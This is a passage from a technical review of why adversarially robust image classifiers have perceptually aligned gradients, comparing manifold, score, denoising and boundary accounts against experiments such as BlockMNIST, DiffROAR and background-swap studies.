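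*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* avoids part of the estimation problem by generating images from a known manifold. For handwritten digits, it trains a variational autoencoder, decodes latent codes drawn at random from a simple distribution, and labels the resulting images with an auxiliary classifier. Every generated image lies exactly on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixel values, and the decoder gives the tangent space at each one.

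This doesn't work well for photographs, because a decoder needs a very long code to generate realistic ones. For CIFAR-10 the researchers instead passed the real images through an autoencoder with 144 latent numbers and used the reconstructions as the dataset. They also studied handwritten letters, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They trained a classifier on each new dataset and measured the fraction of its logit gradient that lay in the tangent space. For a random vector this fraction is about √(k/d), which is 0.10 for the digits.

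On all five datasets, the average fraction for an ordinary network's gradient was above the stated chance level. It was higher still for three methods that turn gradients into explanations: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, and Input × Gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding pixel's value. Input × Gradient had the highest fraction on the digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on the letters and both medical datasets.

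Part of the advantage of Input × Gradient may come from the digit images rather than the network. Digit images hardly vary in their black margins, so the tangent vectors are close to zero there. Multiplying the gradient by the image sets it to zero wherever the image is black, which removes a part of the gradient that would have counted as off-manifold.

Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget raised the fraction on all four datasets tested. On the digits it rose from 0.31 to 0.68, or from about 10% to 46% when squared. So even with an exactly known manifold, roughly half of the robust gradient's squared length was still off it.

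During training, the fraction started at the chance level, rose quickly, and then declined as the ordinary network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. A network trained on random labels also gained some alignment, which must have come from the images alone.

The X-ray result is less secure than the others. The paper gives a chance level of 0.20, but its stated sizes, 7,168 latent dimensions for 57,344 pixels, imply 0.35. The plotted fractions for this dataset reach only about 0.40, so if those sizes are right, much of the advantage over chance disappears.

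The CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile with those of Srinivas and colleagues. For a sample of images, the average fraction of the ordinary network's gradient in the tangent space was 0.27, compared with a chance level of 0.22 calculated from the dimensions the paper gives. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks with little or no regularisation were more sensitive off the manifold than on it, which to first order means a fraction below chance. The training images could account for the difference, since one network was trained only on smooth reconstructions and the others on real photographs. The size of the perturbations could also matter. Whether the fraction for an ordinary network is above chance seems to depend on how one measures it.

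The same paper proves that good generalisation doesn't guarantee alignment. In the proof, the data lie on a closed curve that runs along the first coordinate for half its length and at right angles to it for the other half. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, and there are no data points in a narrow band around zero. The maximum-margin classifier makes no errors, and its gradient always points along the first coordinate. The gradient is therefore tangent to the curve at about half the data points and orthogonal to it at the rest. The classifier's boundary is also as far from the data as possible, so the example counts equally against the idea that robustness guarantees tangent gradients.

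### What people were asked to judge

The researchers also asked 30 students to compare pairs of pictures of gradients and related explanations, without telling them what the pictures were. The students could also answer that the two pictures were similar.

| Comparison | Chose the first | Chose the second | Similar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits: tangent part or orthogonal part | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| Digits: larger or smaller tangent fraction | 315 | 143 | 142 |
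| CIFAR-10: Input × Gradient or plain gradient | 217 | 36 | 47 |

The 2023 workshop version of *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* describes the digit results as judgements of perceptual alignment. But the students were asked which image was "more structured", and the instructions illustrated structure with a letter A beside a scatter of random dots. Structure is a weaker property than perceptual alignment because, as the longer version of the paper points out, even a random vector from the tangent space looks structured, although it has no connection with the network or the class. With such vectors, the vote would probably still have been close to 580 to none.

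The CIFAR-10 question was closer to perceptual alignment, because it asked which picture better highlighted the object. The average tangent fractions were 0.43 for Input × Gradient and 0.27 for the plain gradient. However, Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the photograph, which could help people see the object whatever the gradient looks like. None of the three comparisons was between a robust network's gradient and an ordinary network's.

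A smooth image may also have a large tangent fraction just because it is smooth. The chance level √(k/d) applies to white noise, but a decoder with a short code produces mostly coarse changes. If the 128 tangent directions for CIFAR-10 all lay within the coarsest 768 of the 3,072 patterns that make up an image, a random mixture of those 768 would have a tangent fraction of √(128/768), or 0.41, twice the figure for white noise. Robust gradients are smoother than ordinary ones, so a fairer baseline would be noise blurred to the same degree.

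*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) measures an explanation's complexity by its "expected frequency", which is low for coarse patterns and high for fine grain. One could use this measure to compare a robust gradient with equally smooth noise. If the gradient had a larger tangent fraction than noise of the same expected frequency, smoothness would be a much less likely explanation for its alignment. The paper also measures how much the expected frequency changes when a smoothed function replaces the original network. This is relevant to SmoothGrad because its cleaner picture shows the gradient of the smoothed function.

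### Alignment during model inversion

Research on the model inversion attacks mentioned earlier has produced a closely related measure. The attacker adjusts the image generator's latent code z by following the gradient of a loss L with respect to z. By the chain rule, this gradient is Jᵀ∇ₓL, where J is now the generator's Jacobian. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of the input gradient ∇ₓL that is orthogonal to the generator's tangent space, which helps to explain why these attacks succeed on networks whose input gradients look like noise.

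*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* measures the fraction of the gradient's norm that remains after the projection P, ‖P∇ₓL‖/‖∇ₓL‖. The formula is the same as for the logit gradients above, but it uses the loss gradient and a generator trained on public images of faces. For networks with standard training, the fraction stayed only slightly above chance throughout the attack, even as the network became steadily more confident that the image showed the target person. The attack can therefore succeed with a gradient that is almost entirely off the manifold.

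The researchers suspected that better-aligned networks would leak more, and tested this by rewarding alignment during training. They took the tangent spaces from the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and fine-tuned face classifiers on 64-by-64 photographs of 100 people. The table shows one ordinary network and three aligned versions. Attack accuracy is the percentage of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the right person.

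| Tangent fraction | Test accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.175 | 96.53 | 77.92 |
| 0.253 | 94.92 | 79.68 |
| 0.339 | 93.75 | 80.76 |
| 0.406 | 91.80 | 69.72 |

The gradients looked more meaningful as the fraction rose. Leakage increased by less than three points while the fraction nearly doubled, then dropped by eleven points. The researchers plausibly attribute the drop to lost accuracy, but accuracy fell at every step, so the table doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of alignment. The most aligned network still had about 84% of its squared gradient outside the tangent space.

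The training objective also has a problem. Computing the fraction for every class took too much computation, so the researchers used the fraction for the sum of all the logit gradients. They gave a proof that this bounds the average over classes, but the proof reverses an inequality. For example, two gradients of equal length can lie at 45° to the tangent space, on opposite sides of it, so that their orthogonal parts cancel. The sum then has a fraction of 1, while each gradient has a fraction of only 0.71. Rewarding the sum therefore needn't align the gradient for any single class. It seems to have helped in practice, because the loss gradients during the attack were better aligned too.

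The paper's other method averages the loss gradient over 50 altered copies of the image, without changing the network. With Gaussian noise this is essentially SmoothGrad, and it raised attack accuracy from 86.08% to 88.41% on one network trained on celebrity photographs. Random crops, flips and small rotations raised it to 91.32%. The researchers expected noise to be less effective because networks usually don't train on noisy images. Crops, flips and rotations working better fits the idea that changes along the manifold are more informative, but such changes may also just stop the attacker from exploiting quirks of one exact image.

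### Scores from a denoiser

Srinivas and colleagues estimated the score by giving a clean photograph to a diffusion model's denoiser and applying Tweedie's formula to the output. The formula is exact for an ideal denoiser, but a trained one may be less reliable on clean inputs. At σ = 0.5, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is typically a Euclidean distance of about 28 from the clean one, so the denoiser was trained on almost no inputs as clean as the photograph.

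The noise level also affects what the comparison means. For each dataset, Srinivas and colleagues chose the level that gave the best-looking pictures of the score. They chose it before comparing any gradients, so they did not tune it to get a high similarity. But the target is still the version of the score that looks most like an image, which favors legible gradients. A more demanding test would repeat the comparison at many noise levels. For example, if training on noise makes a network's gradient align with the score of the noisy data, the alignment should be strongest at the noise level used in training.

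They measured resemblance with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes two pictures through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compares the activations. Lower values mean greater similarity, so the published plots show 1 − LPIPS. For ordinary pictures, the metric agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Gradients and scores, however, have positive and negative entries and no natural brightness scale, so one must first convert them into pixel values, which discards their length. LPIPS also has no known chance level for this use, comparable to √(k/d). The similarity between a gradient and the score of a different photograph would provide one.

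On ImageNet and its reduced version, Srinivas and colleagues compared the logit gradient of the predicted class with the score from a class-conditional diffusion model. For full-size ImageNet, they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels before estimating the score. On CIFAR-10, they compared the sum of all ten logit gradients with the score from an unconditional diffusion model.

This sum is the wrong counterpart. In the implicit density model, the score of images regardless of class is

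Σ_j p(j|x) ∇z_j(x)

which weights each class by its probability. The plain sum counts an implausible class as much as the right one. In the introduction's three-coordinate example, at the point (2, 1, 0) with noise variance 0.25, the scores of the two classes are (0, −0.8, 0) and (−3.2, −0.8, 0). The weighted sum is about (−0.005, −0.8, 0), almost exactly the score of the right class. The plain sum is (−3.2, −1.6, 0), which points 63° away from it and mostly towards the wrong class.

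The plain sum is also ten times the gradient of the average logit. The average logit can change without affecting any prediction, so the CIFAR-10 comparison depends on a part of the network that doesn't influence its classifications.

Srinivas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a class-conditional diffusion model and the predicted class's logit gradient, and saw no qualitative difference. This supports the overall trend, but it also suggests either that the logit gradients of different classes are similar or that LPIPS is too coarse to distinguish such different vectors.

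### Would an edge detector score as well?

A denoiser that receives a clean photograph tends to smooth away some of its detail, and subtracting the photograph leaves the negative of whatever the denoiser removed. A simple model shows what this is likely to be. Suppose images followed a Gaussian distribution made up of independent patterns, with a large variance S for coarse patterns and a small one for fine patterns. The best denoiser would multiply each pattern, measured from the average image, by S/(S + σ²). The score would therefore multiply it by

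−1/(S + σ²)

At σ = 0.5, the score multiplies a coarse pattern with variance 25 by −0.04 and a fine one with variance 0.0025 by −3.96, a factor about a hundred times as large. This model's score therefore looks like a photograph with its contrast reversed and its broad areas of light and dark filtered out, which is close to the output of a simple edge detector. A real denoiser preserves strong edges better, so its score would resemble that output less closely, but outlines and texture probably still make up much of the score.

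The gradients of robust networks also follow edges (the correlation on ImageNet was +0.56). These gradients and the score could therefore be similar because both resemble the edges of the same photograph, even if the network has not estimated any density. The obvious control is to run an edge detector on the photograph and compare its output with the score using LPIPS, but Srinivas and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the edge map matched the score as well as the best network's gradient did, the LPIPS result would be much weaker evidence for the score hypothesis.

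A test that uses the wrong class would be harder for an edge detector to pass, because an edge detector's output doesn't depend on the class. A class-conditional diffusion model can estimate the "dog" score at a photograph of a cat, and one could check whether the network's dog gradient matches that score better than its cat gradient does.

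## Which gradients the training loss determines

The score and energy accounts describe the gradient of a logit, while the formulas derived from Bayes' rule describe the gradient of a log-probability. The usual training losses depend only on the probabilities, so they leave part of every logit gradient undetermined.

### A term that the softmax cancels

Take a trained network and any differentiable function g(x) that returns one number for each image. Add g(x) to every logit. The softmax becomes

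exp(z_i + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp z_i / Σ_j exp z_j

because the factor exp g appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The probabilities, the cross-entropy and the accuracy therefore stay the same. So does the posterior gradient:

(∇z_i + ∇g) − Σ_j p(j|x)(∇z_j + ∇g) = ∇z_i − Σ_j p(j|x)∇z_j

But every logit gradient changes by ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are meaningless on their own, although many methods for explaining classifiers rely on them.

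g can be any function. For example, let v be a picture of a teapot and let g(x) = K⟨v, x⟩, so that ∇g = Kv. If K is large enough, the logit gradient of every class at every photograph looks like a teapot, and gradient ascent on any logit produces one, even though the network classifies exactly as before.

The introduction's three-coordinate example is less artificial. With noise variance 0.25, the logits 1.6a and −1.6a give the Bayes-optimal probabilities, and so do the true log-densities of the two classes. At the point (2, 1, 0), the logit gradient for class + is (1.6, 0, 0) with the first pair and (0, −0.8, 0) with the log-densities. If a represents the animal and b the grass, classifiers with the same probabilities can have logit gradients that show only the animal or only the grass.

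Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They added up the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every logit. They compared the original and altered networks using Grad-CAM, which combines the gradient of an output with a layer's activations to produce a heatmap of the image regions that matter for a class. The original network's heatmaps highlighted a football or a dog. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the top-left corner whatever the class, while those computed from probabilities didn't change.

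These heatmaps use gradients with respect to internal activations rather than pixels, but the algebra is the same. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone could alter a published network in this way without affecting its outputs. They also show that further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero.

### Adversarial training leaves the same freedom

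Adding g changes none of the losses L(x + δ, y) at the perturbed images, so adversarial training minimises the same worst-case loss. The projected gradient descent attack also takes the same steps, because it uses the gradient of that loss. The loss on noisy images and the TRADES penalty also depend only on the probabilities. Each of these objectives therefore has the same value for a network whose logits are log-densities as for one with the same probabilities and a different g.

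If the logit gradients of adversarially trained networks nevertheless resemble scores, part of the cause must lie in the architecture, the initial weights, weight decay or the optimiser. For a network with a linear last layer, one can calculate some of their effect, although none of these papers does so. Let h(x) be the features that enter the last layer, so that z_i = ⟨w_i, h(x)⟩ + b_i. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to w_i is

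(p(i|x) − 1[i = y]) h(x)

where 1[i = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Gradient descent therefore never changes the average weight vector w̄ = (1/C) Σ_i w_i. Replacing x by an adversarial example doesn't affect the cancellation. The average also drops out of the derivative with respect to h, so it has no influence on which features the network learns.

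This result still holds with momentum, but not with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately. Weight decay shrinks w̄ towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, 40,000 steps without momentum would reduce w̄ to about 14% of its initial length. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, it would shrink almost to zero.

The gradient of the average logit is thus the gradient of a random combination of learned features. If w̄ were reversed before training and the differences between the w_i were left unchanged, the trained network would have the same features, probabilities and robustness, but the gradient of its average logit would point the opposite way. Both versions are equally likely if the initial weights are Gaussian. The average of the class scores has a definite direction, so the gradient of the average logit can't reliably match it. This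 gradient might still look like an image, because robust features may respond to image-like patterns.

Srinivas and Fleuret left open why ordinary training would fit the implicit density model to the data, and suggested that stochastic gradient descent may implicitly penalise gradient norms. Such a penalty could shape the features, but it couldn't give w̄ the right direction.

### Penalties that depend on the logits

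A penalty on the gradient of the loss or of the probabilities leaves g free, because adding g changes neither gradient. A penalty on the logit gradients does constrain g, though not in the way the score account needs. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of all the logit gradients. For given probabilities, it is smallest when

∇g = −(1/C) Σ_j ∇z_j

so that the new logit gradients sum to zero. Each then shows how its class differs from the average class, without the part that all the classes share.

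Srinivas and Fleuret penalised only the correct class's logit gradient. In principle, a network could reduce this penalty to zero without becoming more robust by subtracting its largest logit from every logit. This leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the correct class's logit constant at every correctly classified image. Their gradient-regularised network evidently didn't do this, since its logit gradients were legible. It would have had to compute this shift from the same features as everything else, which may be difficult. The penalty's success therefore depends partly on what the architecture makes easy.

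Density training determines g as required. Hyvärinen's score-matching objective is lowest when the logit gradient equals the score. Joint energy-based training fits the image energy, which changes whenever g does.

### Does attacking a network protect its gradients?

The 2026 paper *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* claims that the gradients of robust classifiers are hard to manipulate arbitrarily, because the attack used in training depends directly on those gradients. Its method trains a classifier to distinguish two kinds of intermediate image in a generative model, and uses the gradient of the classifier's log-probability to correct the model's samples.

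The claim is false for logit gradients because the attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy, in which any g cancels. For posterior gradients, the claim is true of this manipulation, but robustness is not the reason, since adding g leaves the posterior gradient of an ordinary network unchanged too. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* similarly cites Srinivas and Fleuret's proof as a reason to distrust ordinary classifiers for steering a diffusion model, but the steering uses the posterior gradient, which g does not affect.

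Small, rapid ripples, which can separate accurate probabilities from accurate gradients, do affect posterior gradients. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add such a ripple to the loss. In one direction u of unit length, the ripple can be written as

A sin(m⟨u, x⟩)

With A = 0.001 and m = 10,000, it changes the loss by at most 0.001 but the gradient by up to Am = 10. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the loss gradient is close to zero for confidently classified images, so a small change to the gradient can be larger than the gradient's original value.

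Adversarial training doesn't rule out such a ripple in principle, because the worst loss within the perturbation ball also changes by at most 0.001. It could even encourage the ripple, because if the ripple misdirects the gradient-based attack, the attack finds weaker adversarial examples and the training loss falls. Adversarial training penalises a slope only if it persists over a distance comparable to the attack budget. A penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient acts on the ripple directly, since with these numbers the ripple adds about 50 to that squared length on average. The claim is therefore defensible only for the average behaviour of the posterior gradient over distances similar to the budget.

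In practice, adversarial training seems to improve posterior gradients. In the flow-model paper, the gradients became unstable without it, and extra correction steps no longer consistently improved the samples. The diffusion paper compared an ordinary and a robust classifier as guides for the same ImageNet diffusion model at 128-by-128 resolution. The robust classifier improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85; with no classifier, FID was 5.91. Precision, which measures how realistic the samples are, rose from 0.78 to 0.82, while recall, which measures their variety, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. The gain in FID is small, but human raters also preferred the images made with the robust classifier.

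### Evidence from trained networks

The posterior gradients of adversarially trained networks are perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues visualised loss gradients, and Santurkar and colleagues generated images by minimising cross-entropy. An explanation of these results doesn't need to involve g.

Kaur and colleagues compared the two gradients on a smoothed ImageNet network. Raising the target's logit, averaged over noise, gave images that seemed to resemble the target class better than those from minimising cross-entropy. This might mean that the part of the logit gradient shared by all classes contains useful information about images. But the comparison was by eye, and the step size was 2.0 for cross-entropy and 0.7 for the logit. The gradient estimate was also unbiased for the averaged logit but biased for the cross-entropy.

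That biased estimate is the gradient of the log of the average probability over 20 noisy copies. Differentiating it gives

Σ_k p_k ∇log p_k / Σ_k p_k

where p_k is the target's probability on copy k. Copies that already look more like the target count for more. Early in the ascent, when the target is improbable, one or two copies could dominate the average and make it noisier. A cleaner comparison would use the same noisy copies and step size to raise either z_t or z_t − z̄, where z̄ is the average of all the logits. The difference z_t − z̄ depends only on the probabilities, because it equals log p(t|x) minus the average log-probability of all the classes.

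Srinivas and colleagues' theorem about the Bayes-optimal classifier concerns posterior gradients, but their experiments measured logit gradients. They define the network's output f as a vector of probabilities, so none of their training objectives, as written, depends on g. This includes the penalty on ‖∇f‖² and a further penalty on the squared change in f under noise. Their logit gradients did resemble the score, but these objectives can't explain the part of the resemblance that comes from the shared term.

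The problem is most serious for CIFAR-10, where the experiments used the plain sum of the ten logit gradients, 10∇z̄. If the networks were trained by gradient descent with momentum from Gaussian initial weights, the sum has no preferred sign, yet its similarity to the score rose with robustness. This may be because robust features give image-like gradients in almost any combination and LPIPS is not very sensitive to reversed contrast. A useful check would be to measure the cosine between the sum and the score, which should be close to zero for the adversarially trained networks when averaged over many random seeds.

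The binarized alignment of Etmann and colleagues uses the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and another class's, which cancels the shared term g. Since their observations also hold for this measure, the link between robustness and alignment in their networks probably doesn't come from g. But alignment is a single inner product, so it can't show whether the rest of the gradient resembles a score.

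### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about the two kinds of gradient. The table's right-hand column covers posterior gradients and differences between logit gradients, which do not change when one adds g.

| Account | Single logit gradient | Gradients fixed by the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold robustness | No prediction unless training also limits the shared term | Tangent to the signal manifold |
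| Implicit density, including the energy account | Class-conditional score | Differences between class scores |
| Matching the true label distribution | No prediction | True posterior gradient |
| Noise and denoising | No prediction | Differences between denoised images, divided by the noise variance |
| Distance to the boundary | Aligned with the image only if nearly parallel to the gradient of the lead | Gradient of the lead aligned with the image |

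Only the implicit-density account makes a firm prediction about the shared term, and one can test it without training any new classifiers. Every logit gradient splits into

∇z_i = ∇(z_i − z̄) + ∇z̄

where the probabilities determine ∇(z_i − z̄) and leave ∇z̄ free. A class-conditional diffusion model gives the corresponding split of the scores, into the difference between one class's score and the average class score, and that average itself. One would then compare the matching parts at several noise levels, using the cosine so that the sign counts.

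If adversarially trained networks contain a good density model, ∇z̄ should point along the average class score, and subtracting it from the logit gradient should make that gradient a worse match to the class-conditional score. If they don't, ∇z̄ should match the average score no better than chance, though ∇(z_i − z̄) could still match the difference between the class-conditional score and the average. A joint energy-based model such as JEM would be a suitable control, because its training constrains ∇z̄. If the test found no agreement in the control either, the cause could be the diffusion model's scores or the choice of noise level.

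## Whether robust gradients show class differences or the whole image

A class-conditional score reflects everything that makes an image probable, including the background, while the posterior gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier reflects only what separates the classes. In the introduction's three-coordinate example, the two predictions are orthogonal at the point (2, 1, 0), where the score shows only the grass and the gradient of the log-odds shows only the animal.

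The implicit-density and energy accounts predict that the gradient of a single logit will show the grass. The off-manifold, denoising and true-label accounts predict that gradients will show only the animal, at least when the class probabilities determine those gradients. The boundary account doesn't favor either prediction. Testing these predictions requires images in which we know what is irrelevant to the label.

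### Digits with an irrelevant patch

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built such a dataset, BlockMNIST, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image stacks two 28-by-28 blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same in every image. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks all reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

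The logit gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues found the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits together.

Srinivas and colleagues adapted the design by placing a fixed letter "A" above or below an MNIST digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared how well an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 tolerated each. Both networks tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network. They measured this difference as a ratio of the two tolerances, so it doesn't just reflect the robust network's lower sensitivity to noise in general.

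A distractor that never changes is a poor test, although both experiments seem to favour class differences. By Tweedie's formula, the score is proportional to the denoised image minus the image itself. An ideal denoiser restores a fixed pattern exactly, so at a clean image the score is zero in the pattern's pixels. Digits vary, so the denoised digit differs from the actual one and the score is not zero in the digit's pixels. The score would therefore also show the digit and omit the pattern. The pattern is like the coordinate c in the three-coordinate example, which is always 0, unlike the grass, which varies.

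The noise test has a different problem. Noise on a letter that is always the same makes an image far less probable, so a logit that estimated the log-density would be especially sensitive to it. But the drop in log-density is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities, which Srinivas and colleagues define as the network's output. If they measured the change in these probabilities, a network with a perfect density model would also have tolerated noise on the letter.

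A random letter beside each digit would be a better distractor, because the class-conditional score would then include the letter while the class difference would still omit it.

### Feature leakage

To find out why the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted the pattern, Shah and colleagues made a version of BlockMNIST in which the digit is always in the top block. Ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient at one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. They ruled out traces of the random initial weights as the cause because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

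They analysed leakage in a simpler dataset. In its simplest version, each image has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the others are zero. They proved that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large at all five possible positions of the signal and zero at the other five. Trained networks of width 10,000 behaved this way too. When they trained the same kind of network to resist changes of up to 0.35 per coordinate, its gradient highlighted only the coordinate containing the signal.

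Shah and colleagues conjecture that each hidden unit in the robust network responds to a single coordinate, and only when that coordinate exceeds a threshold. In the classifier they propose, the threshold is 1/3, so a coordinate at 0 activates no hidden unit and contributes nothing to the gradient. They could not prove that adversarial training produces this classifier, but the biases in the trained network were mostly negative, as such thresholds require.

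It is tempting to treat leakage as an error that robust training corrects, but the Bayes-optimal classifier leaks here too. Suppose the signal is +1 in the first coordinate, and add a little Gaussian noise to the data. The closest images of the other class have −1 in one of the other four positions, at a distance of √2, while reversing the signal in place means moving a distance of 2. The ideal denoiser for the other class averages those four images, so the gradient of the log-odds is proportional to

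(1, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The ordinary network's gradient leaks more than the ideal gradient, and the robust network's leaks less. In BlockMNIST itself, turning a 0 into a 1 in place usually takes a smaller change than moving the digit and the pattern. The ideal gradient should therefore be small on the pattern, which fits the robust networks' gradients.

### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

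Nobody knows exactly which pixels of a photograph are irrelevant, so Shah and colleagues devised an indirect test called DiffROAR. It ranks the pixels of each image by the size of the logit gradient, keeps the top k% and sets the rest to zero. One new network trains on these masked images, and another trains on images that keep only the bottom k%. The DiffROAR score is the first network's test accuracy minus the second's. It is positive if pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones, and zero on average for a random ranking.

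For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative when k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Robust networks had positive values, which increased with the attack budget. On CIFAR-10 with k = 20%, the values for three other architectures were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. The loss gradient gave similar results. However, simple fully connected networks had positive values at every k below 100% after ordinary training on photographs of street numbers.

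The main limitation Shah and colleagues acknowledge is that they assume a retrained network uses the same features as the original. The mask may also reveal the label, because the gradients of robust networks tend to follow edges. The remaining pixels may therefore trace the object's outline, which the retrained network could recognise even if the pixel values were uninformative. An edge detector might score well on DiffROAR for the same reason. The results show that robust gradients are large in informative places, but not that they contain only class differences.

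### Informative backgrounds

In real photographs, the background is usually correlated with the label. *Noise or Signal* (2020) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6–14 percentage points more accurate when the new background came from the same class than when it came from a random class, and the difference was larger for networks trained on a nine-class subset.

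Robust networks can depend on backgrounds even more. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and added noise to either the object or the background. Let a_fg be a network's accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg its accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Their measure of relative sensitivity to the object is

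(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise would score 0.33. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all the groups tested, far below ordinary ResNets. This is the opposite of what happened with the letter "A". Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree in all the networks, so they did not reveal the difference.

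In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets with the background swaps from *Noise or Signal*. When the background came from a random class, nine of the ten trained with a Euclidean limit on perturbations lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. One ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean limit lost 18.9% of its original accuracy, against 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

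They explain this using a linear model that predicts Y as ⟨X, θ⟩. An attacker with budget ε can raise the squared error to

(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

For a Euclidean budget, the penalty ‖θ‖_q is the ordinary length of the weight vector. If the object and background carry nearly the same information, two weights of 0.5 predict about as well as a single weight of 1, but the vector's length is only 0.71. The attacker has to divide its budget between the two features. For a per-pixel budget, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way, so spreading the weight helps only if the background feature varies on a larger scale.

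The Bayes-optimal classifier for noisy images also relies more on the background as the noise grows, because noise leaves some uncertainty about the object that the background helps to resolve. In a simple linear example, an object feature with variance 1 fully determines the output, and a background feature with variance 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with the object feature. Without noise, the best linear prediction gives the background no weight. When noise is added to both features, the ratio of the background's weight to the object's is 0.33 for noise of variance 0.25 and 0.59 for noise of variance 1.

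These experiments all measured accuracy, which depends only on the class probabilities. A greater reliance on backgrounds therefore means that the background is often part of the class difference, and it doesn't support the score hypothesis. This is compatible with the hypothesis of Srinivas and colleagues, whose definition of the signal includes a background that is correlated with the label. But it makes their hypothesis harder to test on photographs, because a gradient that highlights the background can count as a success.

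Under the same definition, datasets with many diverse classes may have no distractor at all. This affects the posterior gradient less than the definition implies, because the gradient weights each class by its predicted probability. For a photograph that could be a horse or a zebra, for example, unrelated classes have almost no weight. If horses and zebras appear in similar meadows, the meadow largely cancels out of the gradient, even though it isn't a distractor for the dataset as a whole.

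### Signals that are not sets of pixels

Dividing an image into signal pixels and distractor pixels also fails when the signal is a relationship between pixels. In the earlier two-pixel suppressor example, the best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second pixel removes a disturbance from the first. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) distinguishes these weights from the activation pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the image. The pattern is (1, 0), because changing the signal changes only the first pixel. A picture of the gradient shows the weights, but a person looking for the signal would probably expect the pattern.

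*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors causally. If the object and the lighting both affect a pixel's brightness, knowing the brightness makes the lighting informative about the label. *Feature salience* (2026) applies the idea to watermarks. A network may learn to subtract a watermark unrelated to the label, and an explanation of its prediction may then mark the watermark as important.

Training on noise should reduce this effect. Let the disturbance have variance w, and add independent noise of variance s² to both pixels. If the signal is the label plus Gaussian noise, the gradient of the Bayes-optimal log-odds is proportional to

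(w + s², −w)

With w = 1, the second pixel's weight relative to the first is −1 without added noise, −0.5 when s² = 1, and −0.25 when s² = 3. As the noise increases, the gradient approaches the pattern (1, 0), because subtracting a noisy pixel adds its noise to the result. Noise thus increases reliance on a background that duplicates information about the object, but reduces reliance on one that only helps to remove a disturbance.

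### Drawing a whole object from class differences

Gradient ascent can draw a whole animal, which may seem strange if robust gradients contain only class differences. On the density account, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, raising a logit by gradient ascent leads to a peak of the implicit density, and adding noise at each step would turn the procedure into Langevin sampling. They regard the usual techniques for visualising networks, which add assumptions about natural images and small random shifts, as biased sampling from the same density. If the density is accurate, these procedures should produce a complete picture, including the background.

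Class differences can also produce a whole object, because they depend on which alternatives are plausible. The posterior gradient for a target class is proportional to the denoised image for that class minus the denoised image for all classes. If ascent starts from a blurry seed that the network can't yet classify, the second term averages over many kinds of object. A dog's head, legs, fur and typical background all distinguish it from that average. As the dog becomes recognisable, the plausible alternatives narrow to similar animals, and the gradient concentrates on the features that distinguish the dog from them.

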